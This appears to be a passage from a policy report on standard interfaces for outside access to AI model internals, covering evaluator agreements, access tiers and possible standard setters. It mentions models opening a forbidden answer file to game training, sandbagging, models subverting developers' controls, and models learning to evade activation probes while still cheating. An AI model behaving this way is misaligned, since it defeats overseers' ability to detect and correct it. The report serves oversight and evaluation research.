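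Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*. Its competitor OpenAI added support for remote MCP servers to the Responses API on May 21, 2025, a date given in OpenAI's *How can I use the Chat Completion API?*.

On December 9, 2025, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), would take over MCP. The new foundation started with three projects: MCP, a tool called goose from the payments company Block, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md. OpenAI had already supported MCP for more than six months, so the transfer can't explain why OpenAI adopted it. However, the transfer gave competitors some protection against Anthropic changing the terms on its own.

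The Agentic AI Foundation's neutrality has limits. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for influence over its strategy, its budget and the approval of new projects. But MCP's maintainers still run the project, since Anthropic said its governance model would not change. The foundation has since announced 97 new members and a board chair, David Nalley.

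The available usage figures date from the transfer. *Anthropic Donates Model Context Protocol to Agentic AI Foundation Under Linux Foundation*, arthurdenture's summary of Anthropic's announcement, gives 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits and 10,000 active servers. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the download count is a poor measure of how many people use MCP. Support from rival products is better evidence that MCP has become a standard. The summary lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as supporting it, and OpenAI's current documentation still includes remote MCP servers among its built-in tools.

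### Hugging Face as the common address

People usually identify an open model by its address on Hugging Face. In "Qwen/Qwen3-8B", "Qwen" is the account that published the model and "Qwen3-8B" is the model's name. The Tinker program shown earlier uses this address even though Thinking Machines runs the model on its own service.

The address leads to a set of files. One gives the model's dimensions and names its architecture. Others hold the weights, usually in Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face created. Unlike pickle files, Safetensors files can't contain programs. Hugging Face's Transformers library reads the first file, selects the matching model code and loads the weights into it.

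Model developers and tool builders both benefit from using the same files and library. Developers reach everyone whose software can load their models, and research tools built on Transformers, such as TransformerLens and nnterp, can support many models at once. Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform has more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

Nvidia, whose chips run most of the systems described in this report, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the deal on September 3, 2026, but regulators could still block it. According to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

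Huang promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise. The analyst Charlie Dai argues in ITPro's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers* that open models increase demand for AI hardware, which Nvidia sells. He also thinks rivals might invest in independent repositories.

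Nvidia could favor its own products without excluding anyone. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) cites social media users who noted that Nvidia could make models on the platform run fastest on its chips. Tool developers use Hugging Face's code as the reference for checking their activations. If that code came to rely on features of Nvidia's chips, a research interface hosted on other hardware might have more trouble reproducing the reference values.

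Nvidia couldn't take back the open-source code or the copies of models that people have already downloaded. The single repository where everyone looks for models would be harder to replace. If models were spread over several competing repositories, the same name could refer to different files, so a research request should include a hash of the weights as well as an address.

### Why they spread

All three interfaces began as software that people could use immediately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face released it, and others copied or adopted it before any formal body was involved. Many users wanted to change providers, tools or models without rewriting their programs, so a company could attract them by supporting the common interface. Doing so also cost little compared with the business it might bring.

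None of this required transferring an interface to a neutral body. The chat-completions format spread while OpenAI controlled it, and Hugging Face's platform has always belonged to a company. Neutral ownership seems to matter more later, when many organizations depend on an interface and worry about what its owner might do. Nvidia's purchase gives Hugging Face's users a reason to worry that MCP's users don't have.

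These cases were all successes, so they can't show how often an interface with the same advantages fails. The services that copied Tinker's training calls fit the pattern, but they are too new to show whether it will last.

### How OpenAI narrowed access to token probabilities

Developers have used the log-probabilities in OpenAI's chat-completions format commercially. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer describes using them to estimate a model's confidence in answers based on retrieved documents. This stopped working when the developer switched from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

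The change began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another user in the thread said that no reasoning model since then had returned log-probabilities. In August 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, listed both log-probabilities and logit bias (the small write described in the first section) as unsupported with reasoning models.

OpenAI later restored partial access for some models and then removed it again:

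| OpenAI model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Available |
| GPT-5 mini | Unavailable, according to a user |
| GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning turned off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable, because users can't turn reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Unavailable |

The GPT-5.2 entry comes from OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*. The entries for the GPT-6 family follow from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and those for GPT-6.2 from the guide that replaced it. Even the partial access was unreliable. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports tests in which asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives per token caused a server error, although another user later got 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4.

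OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 tells developers to remove the settings from their requests but doesn't explain why. Users have offered guesses, and one suspected in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that log-probabilities revealed things OpenAI would prefer to hide, including how much its models' results vary between identical requests.

There is also a plausible technical reason for withholding log-probabilities. Suppose a reasoning model works through a multiple-choice question, concludes that the answer is B and then writes "B" with a probability of 99.9%. That figure mostly reflects the model's certainty to repeat its conclusion, and is little evidence that B is correct. This would explain why OpenAI allowed log-probabilities on some models with reasoning turned off, but not why GPT-6.2 users can't get them even as an option with a warning.

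OpenAI may also limit log-probabilities to 20 tokens to keep the width of its models' residual streams secret, though it doesn't give this reason in either guide. If a model calculates 100,000 logits from a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the logits can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways. Someone who collected complete sets of log-probabilities for enough prompts could therefore estimate the stream's width. The limit makes this much harder, but logit bias could help an attacker by pushing other tokens into the top 20.

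Other providers offer little more. Anthropic's main interface returns no log-probabilities, and the evidence on Google is mixed, as the user reports in the first section showed. Jiri_Podivin reported an error with Gemini 2.0 Flash in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, and a reply on Google's forum said that the company's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support log-probabilities. haimaker's *Gemini*, a reseller's documentation, lists them as supported, but a general list is weak evidence for any particular model.

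Open Responses' maintainers adapted the neutral specification to this by making log-probabilities optional in replies on April 24, 2026, according to the project's *Changelog* (2026). A provider can therefore comply fully without ever returning them.

### How far this applies to internals

NNsight and vLLM-Lens already provide working software for a research interface. Their developers could help the interface spread among hosts of open models, where researchers can switch providers and no model developer has to give permission.

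Research interfaces to the internals of closed models have far fewer potential users. NDIF's chat community has about 1,200 members, while Hugging Face has 18 million users. The two figures measure different things, but even a tenfold error would leave a gap of more than a thousandfold. Most researchers who would use these interfaces also have little to spend compared with the companies that buy access to Gemini or Claude.

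Copying the research interface would also take more work than adopting the chat format, which requires a company to translate some text fields. To offer activations, a company has to match standard names to its model's parts, check the values, keep users' experiments separate and stop its secrets from leaking. In return, it might get useful safety findings. Google gained access to paying customers by copying OpenAI's format, but compatibility with NNsight would bring Google few paying customers.

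Commercial uses could change this for some operations, as training draft models did for reading activations in vLLM. If companies began buying access to activations, perhaps to run their own lie detectors, competing developers would have a reason to offer the same calls. Until then, a common format would make it easier for willing developers to open their models to researchers, but it would give others little reason to do so. OpenAI stopped offering log-probabilities on its best models even though they had paying users and were part of the industry's most widely copied format.

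## Who could set the standard?

Most of the AI industry's common interfaces spread because of commercial demand, but few paying customers want access to a closed model's internals. A research interface may therefore need backing from a public authority, a standards body, a trade group or a group of researchers. They could standardize three things, and each requires different strengths.

Suppose an evaluator wants to read the residual stream of an unreleased model. A request format specifies how to name the layer and the tokens, and what the returned numbers mean. An access tier specifies who may send the request and for which models. Terms of access set conditions such as how long the evaluator has, who can see the queries and whether the developer can delay publication.

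A good format depends mainly on engineering skill, but tiers and terms have little effect unless developers have to honor them. Four criteria are useful for comparing the candidates: authority over developers, technical competence, independence from developers, and speed.

### The EU AI Office and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the most legal power of any candidate. It oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request access to a model through an API or other technical means to evaluate it.

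Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that rejects it has to show compliance another way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, and two of its appendices deal with access to internals.

In Appendix 3.4, developers promise adequate access to the teams that evaluate a model for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. This access includes, "as appropriate", "model activations, gradients, logits" and other raw outputs. The teams may consist of the developer's own staff. Appendix 3.5 extends the same promise to independent external evaluators. A developer does not need external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

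Developers may weigh the security risks of deeper access, but beyond the words "as appropriate", the Code has no rule for when an evaluator needs activations and when text is enough. Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels partly to fill this gap.

Appendix 3.4 also doesn't mention changing activations. An evaluator could argue that steering falls under the "other technical details" at the end of the list, but a developer could reasonably disagree. Evaluators have a stronger case for training, because Appendix 3.2 names fine-tuning as a way to draw out a model's abilities.

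Under Measure 3.5, developers promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. Evaluators can use the most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures, but the measure does not list activations. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules or train on evaluators' tests without permission, and they normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These promises are for assessing systemic risk, so researchers with other questions could not rely on them.

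The Code's security rules would also affect the interface. Under Appendix 4.3, developers review any software that can reach unreleased weights and harden it with measures such as output rate limits. A widely used program with published code might be easier to review than one written for a single evaluator. But a strict rate limit could rule out large recordings of activations.

Independent experts led the drafting of the chapter over nine months, with comments from developers and civil society. They recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. That guidance could define "appropriate" access without reopening the Code. They also warned that the office needed many more technical staff, so it would probably have to adopt a request format that someone else had written.

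### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has the opposite strengths. It built vLLM-Lens and the evaluation framework Inspect, and it has published an Engineering Playbook. The Code's lead drafters praised it for hiring experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. These hires know how closed models run in practice. But the institute needs consent to test unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with their developers.

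The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested models under voluntary agreements, but the White House has not given it firmer backing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies signed a document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the signal was that there would be no regulation for now.

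ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage NIST method that organizations can use to design their own assessments. These assessments could include tests of model internals, but the method does not specify the interface calls needed to run them.

Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members also include the European Union, Japan and Singapore. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, about 20 months after its founding. The guidance deals with automated tests of a model's responses, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

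The network could write similar guidance on measuring activations, which would help evaluators in different countries use the same methods. But it cannot make a developer return the activations.

### Formal standards bodies

ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. National standards bodies vote on its documents, and company employees often take part through those bodies. The committee's work includes a standard on how organizations manage AI (ISO/IEC 42001), a series on testing AI systems (ISO/IEC 42119), and a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC TS 6254). These projects could supply definitions and testing principles, but two hosts would need a much more detailed specification to return the same vector.

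An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. NNsight's developers replaced their intervention graph with Python code in less time, so a committee that had started from the graph could have published a standard for a design its main users had already dropped.

NIST has tried to help by preparing a "zero draft" on testing and evaluating AI, a text for ISO and IEC to develop further. NIST expects to have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor. The draft will stay general because the methods are changing quickly.

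CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European counterpart, could have more authority. Companies that follow a "harmonized" European standard are legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code until such a standard exists. JTC 21 might therefore turn the Code's access clauses into something more precise.

A standard from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 would probably take years. The European Commission asked for a first set of AI standards in 2023, and JTC 21 missed the original deadline of April 2025. That request concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not access to frontier models.

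### Trade groups and evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies could introduce a common format on their own servers without waiting for a law, and they know which requests their serving software can handle. The weakness is that they would decide what outsiders may study about their own models.

The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments (2025) describes how member companies use outsiders to confirm their own results, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Its summary recommends such assessments "where appropriate", much like the Code. A month later, the Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) proposed adding an appendix for advanced general-purpose AI to NIST's draft. The appendix could include access to internals, but only if the companies wanted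 it there.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, has experience getting competitors to accept the same measurements. Chipmakers run its MLPerf speed tests under common rules and check one another's submissions. Its AILuminate safety benchmark scores answers to prompts, which requires no access to internals. MLCommons would be a plausible choice to run conformance tests, in which every host loads the same open model and must return the same activations within a stated rounding error.

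The AI Evaluator Forum has concentrated on the terms of independent evaluations. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for them. The forum lists METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the AI research nonprofit Transluce among the early adopters. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce.

AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but Charnock and colleagues, who quote this requirement, note that it does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. An evaluator checking whether a model silently recognizes that it is being tested could argue that the requirement includes access to activations. The developer could answer that the chain of thought is sufficient.

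The forum's independence is also in dispute. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also objects that donors to evaluation organizations can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These objections are one critic's reading of the rules and do not show that any particular evaluation was biased.

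Bak-Coleman's argument about future access matters most for a research interface. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and he doubts that AEF-1 can prevent this. Disclosure rules would not remove the incentive, but a right to access that did not depend on the developer's goodwill would at least weaken it. That is a reason to put an outside authority in charge of the tiers.

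Several other groups have proposed terms. Charnock and colleagues published GovAI's design for embedded assessments three days after the forum's open letter. Nine days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators organize their work around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. Some developers have also published their own principles. If each company chose a different set, evaluators would have to negotiate terms separately with each one.

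### AVERI's assurance levels

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has proposed the most detailed levels for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be about a whole company. The higher levels cover staff interviews, governance and computing hardware as well as models. The costs below are very uncertain, and the readiness estimates date from January 2026.

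| Level | Access to models | Usual length | Possible cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Queries to several versions, chains of thought and logits | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Grey-box access to key systems, with the option to remove safety measures | Months or longer | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
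| AAL-3, high assurance | White-box access to all models | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings, with checks on the hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-2, auditors use internals to look for sandbagging and check that they are examining the model the company has deployed. At AAL-3, they do extensive interpretability research. At AAL-4, audits are meant to detect deliberate deception well enough to support an international treaty.

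These levels differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1, AL2 and AL3, despite the similar names. AAL-1 includes logits, while AL1 includes neither logits nor log-probabilities. AAL-2 takes months and includes staff interviews, while AL2 concerns a single model and can last as little as 20 business days. A developer that promised "level 2 access" could therefore mean either. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood contributed to both papers, so agreement on one vocabulary should be possible.

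The simpler AL scale is the better starting point for a research interface because it deals with access to a model. The AALs could then refer to it when they specify what an auditor needs. RUSI (2026) could contribute its access–risk matrix, which would help in choosing safeguards for each tier.

AVERI does not plan to enforce the levels itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a research institute that aims more to make auditing possible than to become a major auditor. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including money from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI assurance. Gifts from individual employees are different from company funding, but they should still be disclosed.

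For enforcement, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US nonprofit that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The new body would write standards for a government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would combine technical independence with public authority, but most places would need new legislation to create it, so it might arrive late.

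### The people who write the tools

The NDIF team has the strongest claim to have designed a standard request format, since it has run experiments for outside researchers on shared models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented their intervention graph as a technical standard. The team is independent of the frontier developers and can release changes quickly, but it cannot make a company install its software.

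NDIF could publish a short specification that NNsight, TransformerLens, vLLM-Lens and Neuronpedia's interp-engine can all implement, and the UK AI Security Institute could test it on fast serving software. The format should not just be whatever the current version of NNsight accepts, because the other tools have users too and their developers have solved different parts of the problem. The earlier JSON graph would be a better basis than the newer Python code because it is easier for a host to check.

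### Dividing the work

The following ratings are judgments based on each body's record and powers:

| Candidate | Authority over developers | Technical competence | Independence from developers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Strong in the EU | Short of specialists in 2025 | Strong | Moderate |
| CAISI | Weak | Strong in testing | Moderate, as it relies on cooperation | Moderate |
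| UK AI Security Institute | Weak | Strong, including internals | Moderate, as it relies on cooperation | Fast |
| International network | None | Strong in testing | Moderate | Moderate |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | None unless others require its standards | Broad | Mixed | Slow |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Strong if the Commission adopts its work | Broad | Mixed | Slow |
| Frontier Model Forum | Strong if its members agree | Strong | Weak | Potentially fast |
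| MLCommons | None | Strong in benchmarks | Mixed | Moderate |
| AI Evaluator Forum | None | Strong in evaluation | Disputed | Fast |
| AVERI | None | Strong in audit design | Moderate | Fast |
| NDIF team | None | Strong, especially internals | Strong | Fast |

No candidate does well on all four tests, so dividing the work makes more sense than choosing one body. Toolmakers should write the request format, since they will be the first to notice when a new model breaks it. Evaluators and researchers can draft the tiers. The AI Office is the best choice to adopt them, however, because it could explain in guidance which tier counts as "appropriate" for which model. It could also accept the toolmakers' format as one way to provide access, without forbidding others.

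The AI Office could base the terms on the protections already in Measure 3.5 and borrow from AEF-1 where the Code is vague. The terms would not bind a developer outside the EU market, but evaluators elsewhere could ask for them in their contracts. A company that had accepted them in Europe would find it harder to call them unworkable.

### Is it too early?

NIST's reason for keeping its draft general applies even more to research on internals. If a standards body had required developers to offer sparse-autoencoder steering in 2024, when Goodfire launched Ember, companies would have trained dictionaries and built search tools for them. But within two years, Goodfire had deprecated Ember, *AxBench* had found that simple baselines steered better, and Anthropic was promoting a different way to read activations.

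Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A detailed standard could make weak measurements look official. It could also limit researchers' access if developers offered the required calls and refused all other requests.

This objection is strong against standardizing features or specific tests, but weaker against standardizing a small format for activations. Sparse autoencoders, probes and natural language autoencoders all start from activations, so a researcher can change methods and keep sending the same read request. Reading the residual stream and adding a vector to it already work on very different models.

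Even these operations could change. In 2024, ByteDance researchers proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, and DeepSeek researchers later extended the idea. In such a model, "the stream after layer 20" no longer identifies one vector. A format would therefore need version numbers and a way for a host to report which locations its model has.

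Waiting also has drawbacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to reduce the time both sides spend negotiating. Rules against retaliation or long publication delays do not depend on which interpretability method is popular, so there is little reason to postpone them. Tiers are less settled, but the AI Office could adopt them provisionally and revise them on the two-year cycle that the Code's drafters suggested. Request formats should stay experimental for longer, with several hosts testing each version before any regulator requires it.

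## Would frontier developers adopt it?

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let interpretability researchers from Goodfire work inside the company and analyze the internals of its models. Goodfire will use its own platform and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so the deal gives other outsiders no interface. Evaluators elsewhere have received more text, model versions and documents, but rarely a stated right to read or change activations.

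### What outsiders have received

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version that presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. This access was through an API, so METR saw only text. It resembles AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account.

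Evaluators often have little time as well. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but that SecureBio got four. The AEF-1 standard says evaluators often need at least 20.

OpenAI's November program offers more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what its four assessors may receive, depending on the task: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with staff. The list does not include activations. A researcher could compute them by loading a checkpoint into suitable software, but METR's terms mention only "sampling" checkpoints, which normally means collecting text.

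Goodfire's terms are the exception. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire's access includes internal signals from training runs.

| Date | Developer and outsiders | Access beyond ordinary queries | Activations or steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic, a few beta testers | Selected features of Claude | Steering |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, METR | Raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version | None listed |
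| 2026 | Google, AVERI | A private test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a secure enclave | None, text only |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, Apollo Research | Unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Not specified |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, METR | Samples from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Not specified |
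| November 2026 | OpenAI, Goodfire | Internal models and training runs | Internals, with steering not specified |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, Transluce | Raw chain of thought, at least one internal-only model, and safety documents | Not specified |

The November rows describe agreements, not completed work. None mentions fine-tuning, although METR's terms allow "elicitation experiments", which could include it. Meta's Llama models need no such agreement, since anyone can download the weights.

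Apollo's project shows why the missing entries matter. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' controls, including whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. If Apollo can read only the chain of thought, it can test for reasoning that the model writes down, but it would need activations, or results from someone else's probes, to look for reasoning that the model leaves out.

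### The September promises and the November terms

The promises followed the summer's security incidents. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic then named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies, and that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

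"Employee-like access" could include access to internals, though the term isn't explicit about this. An outsider studying hidden deception would expect the same tools as an employee doing the same work, and at Anthropic or OpenAI those tools include probes.

The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer, and it is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. A company could keep the promise about auditing by hiring an auditor just to read its policies and interview its staff.

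In a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI wrote that third-party assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", and it described the confidentiality and publication terms it uses. Avoiding self-confirmation is a reason to seek independent judgment, which an assessor can exercise with or without access to the model's activations.

The November agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that METR's project is narrower than it proposed. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support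 the article's main point that access is limited.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak knew how such visits work because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but as a fired employee he is not a neutral source.

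ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it linked the assessments to its commitments. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be meeting that commitment, and notes that the announcement left out Altman's stronger one.

The agreements do protect some useful disclosures. Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so if it asked for activations, outsiders would learn whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo can also explain how the limits on its work affected its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavorable. But Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Those results will go only to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, in the unredacted report.

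### Access is not yet evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair objection to all these promises, and it applies especially to activations. If an evaluator runs a deception probe on 10,000 transcripts from an unreleased model and the probe never fires, the model may not have deceived anyone, or the probe may not work on that model.

To tell these apart, the evaluator could plant known deceptions and count how many the probe catches. Finding no deception in the other transcripts is informative if the probe catches 90 of 100 planted cases, but means very little if it catches 5. The evaluator therefore needs enough time and freedom to run this control, and the right to publish a disappointing result. A developer that offered activations for four days and required approval over every publication would learn little, even though it had granted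 deep access.

### Laws on disclosure and audits

No US state has required a developer to provide a research interface. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary must cover the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by disclosing that the evaluators had only a small role.

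New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028, which makes it an exception to NPR's report that no law requires outside evaluation. But an auditor can use documents, logs and interviews to check whether a company followed its safety plan. An audit requirement would lead to access to model internals only if the auditor could show that a claim in the plan couldn't be checked without it.

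If a developer's plan claimed that its model does not behave better when it recognizes a test, an auditor could reasonably ask to suppress that recognition and rerun the test. If the plan promised only to "test for deception", reading the test report might be enough. In Europe, the Code of Practice mentions activations, but only "as appropriate".

### Reasons to refuse

Engineering time is a weaker excuse for not adopting a standard interface than it was, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already connected software that reads activations to very large models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes activation probes as the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, which covers all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Anthropic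 uses probes as guardrails on its models' answers.

Opening a developer's existing probing system to outside researchers would still take significant work. An employee's probe can run at one fixed layer, but outside researchers will want to choose the layer, compare several and perhaps change the activations there. To support this, the developer would be adding to a working system rather than building a new one.

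Secrecy is the stronger reason, and it may come to matter more. Booth reports that Goodfire has used probes during training to reward a model for solving a task in the right way. In one test, models had a file of answers to math puzzles and instructions not to open it. Ordinary training taught them to open the file almost every time, and Goodfire used a probe to penalize this. The company has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. If it works on larger ones, developers will use knowledge of a model's internals to train it, and they will guard that knowledge more closely.

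The same development would give outsiders a better reason to ask for access. A model trained against a probe might learn to avoid setting it off while continuing to cheat. An independent check would need a different probe, trained by someone else on the same model's activations.

To guard against leaks, OpenAI will screen Transluce's staff and provide the devices and infrastructure they use. The screening also lets OpenAI veto individual evaluators.

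Developers are less likely to talk openly about embarrassing findings. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit might worry that an outside report on what its model represented internally during an incident would end up in court. But it also has more need of a credible independent report, so the lawsuit could make it either more or less willing to adopt the interface.

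### The NDIF team's case for opening up

NDIF's team has argued since 2024 that closed developers would gain from openness. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, NDIF director Bau (2024) says that businesses would invest more in applications if they could see and control more of the underlying model. He proposed a network of several hosts, some with technical protection against weight theft and others that are neutral parties with no reason to compete with the model's owner or its customers. Bau's commercial argument adds to his team's technical claim that companies such as OpenAI could support its system without revealing their weights.

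He and colleagues from Goodfire, Transluce and MIT made a broader case to the US government in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). They proposed "open inference", in which the developer would keep its weights and training methods private while outsiders ran their code on the model, as they do on NDIF. They also asked for a NIST working group to write the technical standards, and for public money and computing power for interpretability research.

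Their analogy is AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of people and then lost out to companies that helped people use the open web. The comparison is imperfect because AOL controlled access to information that other people could publish elsewhere, while OpenAI sells answers from a model that nobody else has. Customers can also use those answers without understanding how the model produced them.

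Bau and colleagues have better evidence about the effect on research. In March 2025, they reported that work on the internals of reasoning models was concentrating on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, even though they considered OpenAI's reasoning models superior. OpenAI's models offered no access to their computations. This suggests that researchers will study the models whose internals they can access, and that closed developers give up free research on their own models. It doesn't show that OpenAI lost customers as a result.

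The commercial prediction has had little support so far. Goodfire deprecated its public steering service after little more than a year. Yet developers do value analysis of internals. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and IT之家 puts the possible price at more than four times Goodfire's February 2026 valuation. A developer that considers such a purchase wants the findings, but it may prefer to own them.

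According to the same account, Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several developers would be worth more. That gives Goodfire a reason to make one platform work on several companies' models. This could start a de facto standard, but academics would benefit only if Goodfire published the request format and developers let others use it.

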